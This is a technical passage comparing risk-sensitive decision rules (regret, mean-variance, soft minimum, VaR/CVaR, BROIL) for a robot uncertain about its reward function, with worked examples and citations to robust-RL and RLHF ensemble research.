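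Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't cure the paralysis. If we divide every reward under hypothesis 3 by ten, the detour's worst case shrinks from −20 to −2, which is still below zero. When the reference behaviour is available, an option can beat it only if its reward is positive under every hypothesis. Rescaling doesn't change whether a reward is positive or negative, so it affects only the ranking of the options that pass this test.

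Scale does matter for minimax regret. Dividing the rewards under hypothesis 3 by ten lowers the detour's largest regret from 20 to 4, so the robot takes the detour. Multiplying them by any factor below one half has the same effect. The regret rule's choice at the red ground therefore depends on a unit of reward that the robot can't infer from a proxy.

Researchers therefore set the scale by assumption. Cohen and Hutter limit every reward to the range from 0 to 1, and Syed and Schapire require the weights to add up to 1. Another natural choice is to rescale each hypothesis so that its best and worst options differ by exactly 1. At the red ground, this gives the following regrets:

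| Reward hypothesis | Stay | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red ground is ordinary ground | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2. Crossing red ground is destructive | 0.17 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3. Any movement is harmful | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest regret | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three options tie because each is the worst under some hypothesis, and the worst option always has a regret of 1 on this scale. Without hypothesis 3, the detour has the lowest maximum regret, at 0.40.

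Even with a common scale and zero point, some hypotheses are harder to satisfy than others. A worst-case planner concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest score, however little its effort achieves. Harsanyi makes a similar objection to Rawls's principle. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. It would restore one patient to full health and give the other, who is dying of cancer, a few more months. Rawls's principle requires giving the antibiotic to the patient with cancer, because that patient is worse off, no matter how small the benefit.

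Making the ranges equal also discards information about the stakes. In the original table, the best and worst options differ by 10 points if red ground is ordinary and by 36 if crossing it is destructive. Once the ranges are equal, a destructive crossing counts no more than an unfinished errand, even though the size of that loss was the main reason to be careful about red ground.

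## Mean minus variance and the soft minimum

The worst-case rule and minimax regret ignore how probable each hypothesis is, and the average ignores how widely the hypotheses disagree. Two other rules account for both. *Mean minus variance* subtracts a penalty for disagreement from an option's average reward. The *soft minimum* gives extra weight to low rewards, with a parameter that sets it anywhere between the plain average and the worst case. At the red ground, either rule can select the detour without dropping the hypothesis that all movement is harmful.

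### A penalty for disagreement

Suppose an option earns rᵢ under hypothesis i, which has probability pᵢ, and let μ be its average reward. Its variance is

σ² = Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − μ)²,

and the rule gives it a score of μ − λσ². Somebody has to choose λ, which is zero or positive. The larger it is, the more the robot avoids options on which the hypotheses disagree.

| Option | Average | Variance | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 1 |
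|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 5.74 | 6.7 | 5.73 | 5.41 | −0.95 |
| Shortcut | 6.10 | 137.8 | 5.96 | −0.79 | −131.7 |

The robot takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.36 / 131.1, or about 0.003, and stays where it is when λ is above 5.74 / 6.69, or about 0.86. Between these values it takes the detour. The upper limit is about 300 times the lower one, so in this example a designer doesn't need to choose λ precisely to get sensible behaviour.

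The rule also avoids Harsanyi's objection that the worst-case rule treats an unlikely danger the same as a likely one. If the probability that all movement is harmful were one in a million, the detour's variance would fall to about 0.0007, and the robot would take the detour at any λ up to about 8,900.

### Higher rewards, lower scores

Variance measures distance from the average in both directions, so the rule penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. An option worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0 has the same average (1) and variance (9) as one worth −8 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 2. The two get the same score at every λ, although only the second can do harm. The pot of gold, worth +50 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, has a variance of 123.5, mostly because the gold is so valuable. A robot with λ above 0.38 therefore leaves it alone.

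The rule can make the robot reject an option that is never worse than the alternative. An even chance of 0 or 10 has an average of 5 and a variance of 25. At λ = 1 it scores −20, so the robot prefers a certain 0. It would also prefer a certain loss of 15, which is worse than either result of the gamble.

A short calculation shows when this happens. Raising the reward under hypothesis i by a small amount ε raises the average by pᵢε and the variance by about 2pᵢ(rᵢ − μ)ε. The score therefore falls if

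rᵢ > μ + 1/(2λ).

Under mean minus variance, raising a reward that is already more than 1/(2λ) above the option's average lowers the option's score. The shortcut is worth 10 if red ground is ordinary, 3.9 above its average. At any λ above 0.13, a shortcut that saved more time would therefore score worse.

Investors use the same rule to weigh a portfolio's average return against its variance, and economists have argued about this fault for decades. In *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, Johnstone and Lindley (2013) trace the argument to the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch and illustrate it with two lottery tickets. One pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and the other pays 45 or −5 with the same odds. The first has an average of 10 and a variance of 225, and the second has an average of 20 and a variance of 625. The tickets score equally at λ = 0.025, and at any higher λ the ticket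 with the smaller prize scores higher.

Borch concluded in 1969 that nobody could rationally rank investments by mean and variance alone, and later promised to warn students that "such analysis must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Johnstone and Lindley think this conclusion is too strong. The tickets show that a person can't sensibly be indifferent between *every* pair of gambles with a given pair of means and variances, but some such pairs may still be equally good. Whether the fault matters depends on the gambles the robot can expect to face. A few sharply different hypotheses, such as ordinary ground and destructive ground, can easily produce the fault.

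### Units and reference points

The size of λ is meaningful only relative to a unit of reward. If every reward becomes ten times as large, averages grow tenfold and variances a hundredfold, so λ has to shrink by a factor of ten to leave the choices unchanged. At the red ground, the robot would then choose the detour for λ between about 0.0003 and 0.086. As with the regret rule, the robot can't get the unit from the proxy.

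Replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, removes this problem because averages and standard deviations grow at the same rate. The other fault remains. The even chance of 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so it still loses to a certain 0 if the penalty is more than one standard deviation.

The choice of reference point matters as well. Adding the same constant to every reward under every hypothesis doesn't affect the robot's choice, but adding a different constant under each hypothesis changes the variances. Suppose the robot measures rewards relative to the detour instead of staying put. The detour is then worth 0 under every hypothesis. The shortcut is worth +4, −36 and 0, with an average of 0.36 and a variance of 130.9, and staying put has an average of −5.74. The robot now takes the detour at every λ above about 0.003, whereas before it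 stayed put once λ exceeded 0.86. A very cautious robot chooses whatever its designer has made the reference, as it does under the worst-case rule.

### A monotone repair

A rule is *monotone* if raising an option's reward under some hypothesis never lowers its score. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, modify the variance rule to meet this condition. Their version keeps the ordinary score wherever higher rewards raise it, and elsewhere it is the best monotone approximation to the ordinary rule. *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* calls it the minimal modification that respects a rational ordering of investments.

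To compute the repaired score, the robot can imagine throwing away surplus reward before it applies the ordinary formula. At λ = 1, given an even chance of 0 or 10, it would throw away 9 of the 10 points. This leaves an even chance of 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.25, so the robot now prefers the gamble to a certain 0. By the same calculation, the robot collects the pot of gold at any λ below 4.75, up from 0.38 with the ordinary formula.

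But an even chance of 0 or 100 also scores 0.25, because the robot discards 99 points instead of 9. Improving an outcome never lowers the score under the repaired rule, but it may not raise it either. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang and Chen, 2024) extends the rule to a class of rules under which an improvement always raises the score. None of this changes the range of λ for which the detour scores higher at the red ground. The robot gives up the detour there because of a possible loss, and the repair only concerns possible gains.

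### The soft minimum

The soft minimum avoids these faults without a patch. With R for an option's uncertain reward, E for the average over the posterior and η for a positive parameter, it is

S = −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηR)] = −(1/η) log Σ pᵢ exp(−ηrᵢ).

The exponential turns low rewards into very large numbers and high rewards into numbers near zero. The robot averages these numbers, then takes the logarithm to convert the average back to the scale of rewards.

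Economists would call S a *certainty equivalent*, the sure reward that somebody would accept in place of the gamble. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) derives it from the utility function (1 − exp(−ηr))/η, which always increases with reward, but at a decreasing rate. Higher rewards therefore always raise S, and S always lies between an option's lowest and highest rewards. The even chance of 0 or 10 scores 0.35 at η = 2, so it beats a certain 0 or any certain loss.

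At the red ground, the scores are:

| Option | η = 0.001 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 5.74 | 4.83 | −10.8 |
| Shortcut | 6.03 | −7.94 | −25.2 |

The robot takes the detour when η is between about 0.005 and 0.21. It takes the shortcut when η is lower and stays put when η is higher.

The behaviour at small η follows from the series for the exponential and the logarithm. When η is small, exp(−ηR) is close to 1 − ηR + η²R²/2. Its average is 1 − ημ + η²E[R²]/2. Taking the logarithm and keeping terms up to η² gives −ημ + η²(E[R²] − μ²)/2, and the bracket is the variance. Dividing by −η,

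S ≈ μ − (η/2)σ².

As η goes to zero, the soft minimum approaches the mean μ. For small positive η, it is approximately mean minus variance with λ = η/2. The next term in the expansion is η²/6 times the average cubed deviation from μ, which is positive when the extreme rewards are mostly above the mean and negative when they are mostly below it. The soft minimum therefore gives different scores to the two gambles that the variance rule scores equally. At η = 0.1, the gamble with a small chance of 10 scores 0.65 and the one with a small chance of −8 scores 0.41.

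For a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, every term after the variance is zero, so the two rules coincide exactly. This case matters for inverse reward design, because a weight that training never tested keeps its prior, and priors are often bell curves. Recall the path that earns g from familiar features and contains an amount k of an unfamiliar feature. If the unfamiliar weight has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s, the path scores

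g − (η/2)k²s².

The worst-case rule over the full bell curve forbade every such path, however small k was. The soft minimum applies a finite penalty instead. With s = 10 and η = 0.1, the penalty is 5 points for one unit of unfamiliar ground and 20 points for two, so a robot with 6 points to gain will cross one unit but not two.

When η is large, the lowest reward dominates the sum. The score is at least the lowest reward r_min, because no term exp(−ηrᵢ) is larger than exp(−ηr_min). It is at most r_min + log(1/p_min)/η, where p_min is the probability of the hypothesis that gives the lowest reward. As η grows, this upper bound falls toward r_min, so the score approaches the worst-case reward.

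Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same formula to an agent that is uncertain which decision process it is in. They average the total reward over chance events within each candidate process, then apply the exponential across the candidates. Applying the exponential first would also make the agent averse to ordinary bad luck, such as a slip on the ice. Their experiments give only weak support for the method. In a small grid, averaged over about 100 runs, the cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the agent with the mildest setting, equivalent to η = 0.001, was overly cautious, while those at 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. The formula predicts more caution as η increases, so something in the training probably mattered more than η did.

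### An adversary who pays to change the probabilities

The soft minimum also answers a question about untrustworthy probabilities. Suppose an adversary can replace the robot's probabilities p with others, q, but has to pay for the change. The payment is 1/η times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero if q equals p and grows as they move apart. The adversary picks q to minimise

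Σ qᵢrᵢ + (1/η) Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The adversary's best choice is qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−ηrᵢ)/C, where C = Σ pᵢ exp(−ηrᵢ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this q, log(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals −ηrᵢ − log C, so the penalty (1/η) Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals −Σ qᵢrᵢ − (1/η) log C. Adding the average reward Σ qᵢrᵢ leaves −(1/η) log C, the soft minimum. Any other q would raise this total by 1/η times its divergence from the best one.

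When the robot considers the detour, the adversary raises the probability that all movement is harmful from 1 percent to 3.6 percent at η = 0.05, and to 65 percent at η = 0.2. At η = 0.2, the detour's average reward under the distorted probabilities is −10.8, but the adversary's penalty for the distortion adds 11.7, so the score is still slightly positive, at 0.85.

Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, use this construction for a decision maker who has several statistical models and doesn't trust the prior over them. The robot is in a close to identical position, with reward hypotheses in place of models. They note that the adversary shifts probability towards bad outcomes. They separately treat a decision maker who distrusts the models' predictions. The mathematics is similar, but reweighting the reward hypotheses helps only a robot that doubts its prior,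 not one that doubts every hypothesis.

To explain why the adversary's penalty should take this form, Hansen and Sargent cite a theorem by Strzalecki. It concerns a general class of rules in which the adversary faces a convex penalty. If such a rule also satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle, that results two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them, the penalty must be a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the red ground, both routes are worth −20 if all movement is harmful. Under the soft minimum that shared term cancels, so the hypothesis affects whether the robot sets out but not which route it prefers.

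The variance rule also has an adversary, and the rule's flaw is that this adversary may use negative probabilities. The penalty for changing the probabilities from pᵢ to qᵢ is 1/(4λ) times Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)². Given an even chance of 0 or 10 at λ = 1, the adversary assigns the 0 a probability of 5.5 and the 10 a probability of −4.5. The average becomes −45, the penalty adds 25, and the score is −20. If the probabilities must be zero or above, the adversary's best choice is to make the 0 certain. The average is then 0 and the penalty adds 0.25, so the score is 0.25, which is the score under the monotone repair.

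Instead of a penalty for divergence, the adversary can have a fixed limit, and may use any probabilities within that divergence of the robot's own. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) relates several games of this kind to one another and to worst-case choice over a set of probabilities. A practical advantage of the limit is that the unit of reward doesn't matter, because multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which probabilities the adversary can use. At the red ground, the robot takes the detour for limits between about 0.0008 and 0.53.

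### Distrust or taste?

Since the logarithm preserves order, ranking options by the soft minimum gives the same order as ranking them by the average of −exp(−ηR). Hansen and Sargent point out that this is ordinary expected utility with a curved utility function. So a robot that distrusts its probabilities makes the same choices as one that trusts them but dislikes risk in the designer's reward.

If the soft minimum is read as a dislike of gambling, it faces the earlier objection that it counts the same harm twice. That objection doesn't apply if it is read as distrust of the probabilities, so the case for the soft minimum is strongest where the probabilities are least reliable, as they are for terrain that training never covered.

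Armstrong would still prefer an average. He argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that anyone who uses a minimum or a smooth minimum should be able to say why it works better, and can then use that reason to improve the probabilities and utilities in the average. A designer who worries that some variable, such as suffering, becomes disastrous below a certain level can write utility functions that fall steeply there. A hard minimum contains no information about trade-offs, so once one variable is negative, a robot that maximises the minimum will give up any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of improving that variable.

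That reply works when the designer can name the worry. A designer who suspects the prior without knowing which part is wrong has nothing specific to put into the average, but can still act on the suspicion by using the soft minimum. A commenter on Armstrong's post raises a different exception, in which an opponent with a limited number of landmines wants a vehicle to hit one, and every route crosses some possible landmine locations. The right probabilities then depend on how the opponent would respond to the driver's strategy, so the driver has to solve for the worst case. The optimizer's curse can do similar damage when a planner searches for high scores, even though nobody chooses the intended reward to work against the robot.

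### One formula for the common ensemble rules

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer and then train the language model to score well on it. Some train several reward models, an *ensemble*, and combine their scores by the average, the minimum, or mean minus variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from the soft minimum. The derivation uses the adversary who is penalized for making changes, and the paper's parameter β is 1/η. The soft minimum approaches the average as the penalty grows without limit, and the minimum as the penalty shrinks to zero. Cutting off its series after the second term gives mean minus variance.

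Mean minus variance gives the same result as the soft minimum, at corresponding settings, if the scores follow a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues show how the two can differ otherwise, using an example in which eight of ten reward models give an answer a high score and two give it a low one. As caution increases, the soft minimum falls smoothly towards the lowest score, but the variance rule falls below it, to a value that no weighted average of the ten scores could produce. If the high scores are 10 and the low ones 0, the average is 8 and the variance is 16, so the variance rule gives −8 at λ = 1. The soft minimum at the corresponding η of 2 gives 0.8.

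Even so, they recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 percent, and the higher terms are even harder to estimate. Soft-minimum scores computed directly from a small sample are also too high on average. In the red ground example at η = 0.3, the detour scores −4.8 over the whole posterior. A sample of 20 hypotheses misses the one that forbids all movement about 82 percent of the time, and if nothing else in the sample penalizes the detour, the detour scores +6. But the soft minimum settles at −4.8 as the sample grows, whereas the worst case can only fall further.

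The paper is a derivation with no training results of its own, and it leaves open two important choices, the direction of the adjustment and the size of η. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian argument based on a common model of reward-seeking behaviour gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty *raises* an option's score. They choose the pessimistic version because they want to prevent reward hacking. They set η from the coefficient that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, which removes one free parameter, but they acknowledge that the two quantities serve different purposes and needn't be equal.

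### Larger stakes, more caution

Like λ, η depends on the unit of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the choice as doubling η. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes the general property behind this, which is that the soft minimum (called the entropic risk measure in finance) isn't *positively homogeneous*, so doubling every reward doesn't simply double the score.

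This is a nuisance when the unit is arbitrary, but some people have asked for this behaviour. In the comments on *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, one commenter proposed a rule that starts close to the average and approaches the worst case as the AI's resources grow, and another wondered about a soft minimum. With a fixed η, the soft minimum does roughly what the first commenter wanted. At η = 0.05, the robot takes the detour. If all the rewards were a hundred times smaller, it would take the shortcut, and if they were ten times larger, it would stay put.

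The same property makes the robot's behavior on repeated errands depend on how far ahead it plans. A mistake about the reward doesn't average out over trips, so three trips along the detour are worth +18 if movement is acceptable and −60 if it is harmful. At η = 0.05, one trip scores 5.5, two score 9.7, three score 10.1, four score 3.4 and five score −10.7. A robot that plans the whole week at once therefore makes three trips, while one that plans each morning, without counting the trips already made, goes every day. The designer's wishes and the robot's evidence are the same in both cases, so the robot's caution depends on its planning horizon as well as on η.

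### How long a hypothesis keeps its veto

Every term in the sum Σ pᵢ exp(−ηrᵢ) is positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −η gives, for every hypothesis i,

S ≤ rᵢ + log(1/pᵢ)/η.

An option's score can't exceed this bound, however good the option is under the other hypotheses. The hypothesis that all movement is harmful gives the detour a bound of −20 + 4.6/η, which is negative once η is above 0.23. The exact limit was 0.21, so this one hypothesis accounts for nearly all of the robot's refusal.

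If the hypothesis becomes less probable while the loss stays fixed, the veto eventually ends. At η = 0.3, the robot refuses the detour when the probability that all movement is harmful is 1 percent, but it would accept if that probability fell below about 0.2 percent.

If the loss can grow, a hypothesis's low probability does much less to stop it from deterring the robot. Suppose an option is worth +6 unless one hypothesis is true, in which case it causes a loss. The table shows how large the loss has to be before the robot prefers to do nothing.

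| Probability of the hypothesis | Average | Mean minus variance, λ = 0.05 | Soft minimum, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 594 | 94 | 38 |
| 1 in a million | 6 million | 10,900 | 130 |
| 1 in a billion | 6 billion | 346,000 | 199 |

Under any of the three rules, a large enough loss can rule out an option, however small the probability p of that loss, provided p is above zero. As p falls, the loss required grows in proportion to 1/p under the average, roughly with 1/√p under mean minus variance, and only with log(1/p) under the soft minimum. At η = 0.1, making a hypothesis ten times less probable raises the loss required under the soft minimum by only about 23 points. Improbable losses therefore rule out options much less easily under mean minus variance than under the soft minimum, which it approximates.

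The score therefore depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Unfamiliar ground had a finite penalty under a bell curve because the curve's probabilities fall faster than the exponential grows. If the prior for the unfamiliar weight instead falls off on both sides in proportion to exp(−|w|/10), then at η = 0.1 the sum is infinite for any path with one unit or more of the unfamiliar feature, and the score is minus infinity. With still heavier tails, where the probability of a loss shrinks only as a power of its size, the robot refuses every path with any amount of the feature at any positive η, as it did under the worst-case rule. For heavy-tailed cases, Hahami and colleagues suggest rules based on quantiles, such as the tail average.

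## Percentiles and tail averages

Some rules score an option using only a fixed share of the probability, such as the worst 5 percent. To find that share, q, we sort the hypotheses by the reward each gives the option, from lowest to highest, and mark off the first q of the total probability. The *percentile rule* scores the option by the reward at the cutoff, which is the highest reward the option has at least a 1 − q probability of reaching or exceeding. The *tail average* is the average reward within the worst share, weighted by probability. People in finance call the percentile score value at risk (VaR) and the tail average conditional value at risk (CVaR).

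Papers use two opposite notations for the share of worst cases being averaged. For the worst 5 percent, Brown and colleagues write 0.95, as do Wang and Zhou (*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), while Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) write 0.05. A setting of 0.9 therefore means a cautious robot in the first notation and a nearly risk-neutral one in the second. The figures below always give the worst share.

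At the red ground, with staying put worth zero, the scores are:

| Worst share | Percentile: detour, shortcut | Choice | Tail average: detour, shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −20, −30 | Stay | −20, −30 | Stay |
| 4% | +6, −30 | Detour | −0.5, −30 | Stay |
| 5% | +6, −30 | Detour | +0.8, −30 | Detour |
| 15% | +6, +10 | Shortcut | +4.3, −16 | Detour |
| 95% | +6, +10 | Shortcut | +5.7, +5.9 | Shortcut |

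The worst 5 percent of the detour consists of 1 percentage point at −20 and 4 points at +6, which average 0.8. At 4 percent, only 3 points at +6 remain, and the average drops below zero. A planner using the percentile rule takes the detour for any share between 1 and 10 percent, while one using the tail average takes it between about 4.3 and 91 percent.

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every score under either rule by ten, so q, unlike λ and η, doesn't need adjusting when the unit of reward changes. Both rules also work better with heavy-tailed priors. The prior proportional to exp(−|w|/10) sent the soft minimum to minus infinity, but under the same prior, one unit of the unfamiliar feature lowers the score by 23 points with the 5th percentile and by 33 with the average over the worst 5 percent.

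### Computing the tail average

Averaging every reward at or below the percentile gives the tail average for smooth distributions, but not for those where many outcomes share the same reward. The detour's 5th percentile is +6, which is also its highest reward, so this method would average the whole distribution and give 5.74.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that avoids the problem. Written for rewards, their formula is

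tail average = max over σ of [ σ − (1/q) · E[max(0, σ − R)] ],

where R is the option's uncertain reward and σ is a threshold. The term max(0, σ − R) is the shortfall, the amount by which the reward misses the threshold.

Raising σ by one point adds a point to the first term. It also adds a point to the shortfall under every hypothesis whose reward is below σ, which subtracts P(R < σ)/q from the total. Raising σ therefore increases the total as long as less than q of the probability lies below it, so the best σ is the percentile. Shortfalls then occur only within the worst share, and dividing by q turns their overall average into an average over that share. For the detour at q = 0.05, the best σ is 6, and the formula gives 6 − (0.01 × 26)/0.05 = 0.8. Setting σ to 0 would give −4, and setting it to 10 would give −75.2.

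The formula lets a planner search for the threshold and the plan at the same time. The tail average never exceeds the percentile, so a plan with a good tail average has a percentile score that is at least as good.

### Raising the penalty

Suppose hypothesis 3 now rates any movement at −2,000 instead of −20, still with a probability of 1 percent.

| Rule | Stay | Detour | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
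| Average | 0 | −14.1 | −13.7 | Stay |
| Soft minimum, η = 0.05 | 0 | −1,908 | −1,908 | Stay |
| Tail average, worst 5% | 0 | −395 | −424 | Stay |
| 5th percentile | 0 | +6 | −30 | Detour |

The detour's score is negative under the soft minimum and the tail average for any η or q, because neither score can exceed the plain average, which is negative. The percentile can exceed the average, because lowering the worst 1 percent of rewards reduces the average but doesn't change the 5th percentile.

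The tail average responds to penalties much smaller than 2,000. Rigter and colleagues describe an equivalent definition in which an adversary may multiply any probability by up to 1/q. At q = 0.05, the adversary can raise hypothesis 3 from 1 percent to 20 percent, and a penalty of 24 is then enough to stop the robot, compared with 630 under the ordinary average. But the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 20, so if the hypothesis had a probability of one in a million, the penalty would have to reach about 300,000. Under the soft minimum at η = 0.1, a penalty of about 130 would be enough.

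Ignoring a slice of probability therefore prevents a far-fetched hypothesis from ruling out a plan, but it also hides real, rare catastrophes. Suppose the 1 percent hypothesis were that the detour crosses a burial site and the designer would be horrified to see a robot drive over it. The numbers in the detour's column could be the same, and the percentile rule would still choose the detour.

A planner that searches many plans makes this worse. The plausibility cutoff removes the same improbable hypotheses from every comparison, but the percentile rule ignores whichever ones are worst for each plan, so it favours plans whose harm fits inside the ignored share. If the probability of destructive red ground fell from 9 percent to 3 percent, the shortcut's 5th percentile would rise from −30 to +10, although its tail average would still be −20. A robot using the percentile rule would then take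 the shortcut, even if the crossing were a thousand times more destructive.

### Coherence and diversification

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four *coherent*. For scores of rewards, they amount to the following:

- Raising a reward never lowers the score.
- Adding a certain amount to every reward raises the score by that amount.
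- Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies the score by it.
- The rewards of two options added together score at least as much as the two separate scores added together.

The tail average has all four properties. The percentile rule lacks the last one, which is why Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, warned that value at risk can discourage diversification.

Suppose a robot must make ten trips, each over red or blue ground. Each color has an independent 4 percent chance of being destructive. A trip is worth +6 on harmless ground and −100 on destructive ground. If all ten trips cross red ground, the total is +60 with 96 percent probability, so the 5th percentile is +60. If the robot makes five trips on each color, the chance that at least one color is destructive rises to 7.8 percent, and the 5th percentile falls to −470. Under the percentile rule, the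 robot therefore makes all ten trips on one color, with a 4 percent chance of losing 1,000. If it instead maximizes the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes, it splits the trips, because that average is −487 for the even split and −788 for a single color.

Coherence is a weak test, though, because the plain average and the worst case also have all four properties. A planner that uses a coherent rule can still act recklessly or be too cautious to act at all.

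### Which rule can a planner optimise?

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied percentile criteria for uncertain rewards and transitions and found that some forms can be solved efficiently while others are "highly intractable". If the weights follow a bell curve, the 5th percentile of a path's reward is its average minus 1.64 standard deviations. If the weights are a list of arbitrary samples, the planner has to choose which samples to ignore. A plan with a good 5th percentile over 100 equally likely samples must do well on at least 95 of them, and there are about 75 million ways to choose the other five.

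Standard planning methods don't work for percentiles because they build a plan's value from the values of its parts, and a plan's percentile generally can't be computed from the percentiles of its parts. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, use two nested searches to handle uncertainty that comes from chance outcomes. The inner search finds the policy least likely to fall below a target, and the outer search adjusts the target. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead approximates the percentile by planning for the worst case over a chosen set of models.

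A percentile is easier to use as a guarantee than as an objective. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) look for a policy that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, falls short of the best one by at most ε. This guarantee is easy to understand, but it doesn't limit how bad the policy can be in the remaining δ of the posterior.

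The tail average is much easier to optimise than the percentile. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended their method to lists of separate scenarios, where linear programming can solve large problems. The method therefore applies to a posterior sample, which is a list of this kind.

### Blending the average with the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik used this approach for uncertain rewards. Their method, BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), picks the policy with the highest value of

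b × average + (1 − b) × tail average,

where the blend b runs from 0 to 1. They designed it for robots that learn from demonstrations, but it accepts any posterior, including one from inverse reward design. The linear program's unknowns are the threshold σ and how often the policy takes each action in each state. Total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so the problem stays linear. A laptop solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

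Even a small b can get the robot moving when its paralysis is mild. With a worst share of 4 percent, a robot using only the tail average stays at the edge of the red ground, but a blend with b = 0.1 gives the detour a score of 0.12, so the robot takes it. If the penalty for moving is 2,000, no blend helps, because the average and the tail average are both negative.

In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, a factory owner decides when to replace parts in a machine that ages through four stages. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and defined the tail as the worst 1 percent. The policy never replaces parts at b = 1, while at b = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values of b gave up a little average reward for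 a large improvement in the tail.

BROIL has an absolute version, which optimises total reward, and a baseline version, which optimises the margin over a demonstrator. The two versions took different routes on the grid of red and white cells, where Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with two older methods. LPAL, which plans for the worst case, avoided red cells but copied the demonstrator's feature totals so closely that it sometimes wandered before reaching the exit. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL beat both on average margin and tail margin. But the comparison used the same posterior and measures that BROIL optimises, so BROIL was almost certain to win, and the result doesn't show which policy a real designer would have preferred.

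The baseline version can also lead the robot to take risks that it would avoid using the plain average. In the red-ground example with the penalty of 2,000, if the detour is the baseline, staying put is worth −6 under hypotheses 1 and 2 and +2,000 under hypothesis 3. Its worst 5 percent averages −6, because the +2,000 lies outside the tail, so the robot takes the detour. Staying put is still better by 14.1 points on the plain average. Ignoring hypothesis 3 is sensible if the baseline really is safe and the hypothesis is too pessimistic, but if the baseline is unsafe, the rule ignores a valid warning.

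### Learning a policy from experience

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known transition rule. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by trial and error. In each round, the system runs the current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every hypothesis, and finds the threshold σ. It then makes high-scoring actions more likely, weighting each hypothesis by pᵢ × (b + (1 − b)/q) if the policy's score under it is at or below σ, and by pᵢ × b otherwise. With b = 0 and a worst share q of 5 percent, training considers only the hypotheses under which the policy currently does badly. Rescoring the same trajectories under each hypothesis takes computing time but no extra driving.

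In one test, which resembles the red ground, a simulated robot heads for a goal with grey areas of uncertain value in its way. Their value is −500 or −40 with 5 percent probability each, 0 with 20 percent, +40 with 30 percent and +50 with 40 percent. The average is +5, so a robot with a high b drives straight through. At b = 0.45 it partly avoids the grey areas, and at low b it takes a longer way round. The worst 10 percent of outcomes average −270, but the distribution's 15th percentile is 0, so a rule based on that percentile would treat the grey areas as harmless.

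The Lavaland experiments did not include a robot that inferred a posterior and then maximised average reward. Javed and colleagues included one, called Bayesian REX, which uses the same posterior as PG-BROIL. They tested both methods on two tasks where people had given only a few preferences between demonstrations. In one, a robot collects trash in a white area and should stay out of the grey border. In the other, a robot arm reaches for a target near a region that no demonstration had entered.

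| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in untested region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |
| Bayesian REX, average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Copying the demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |

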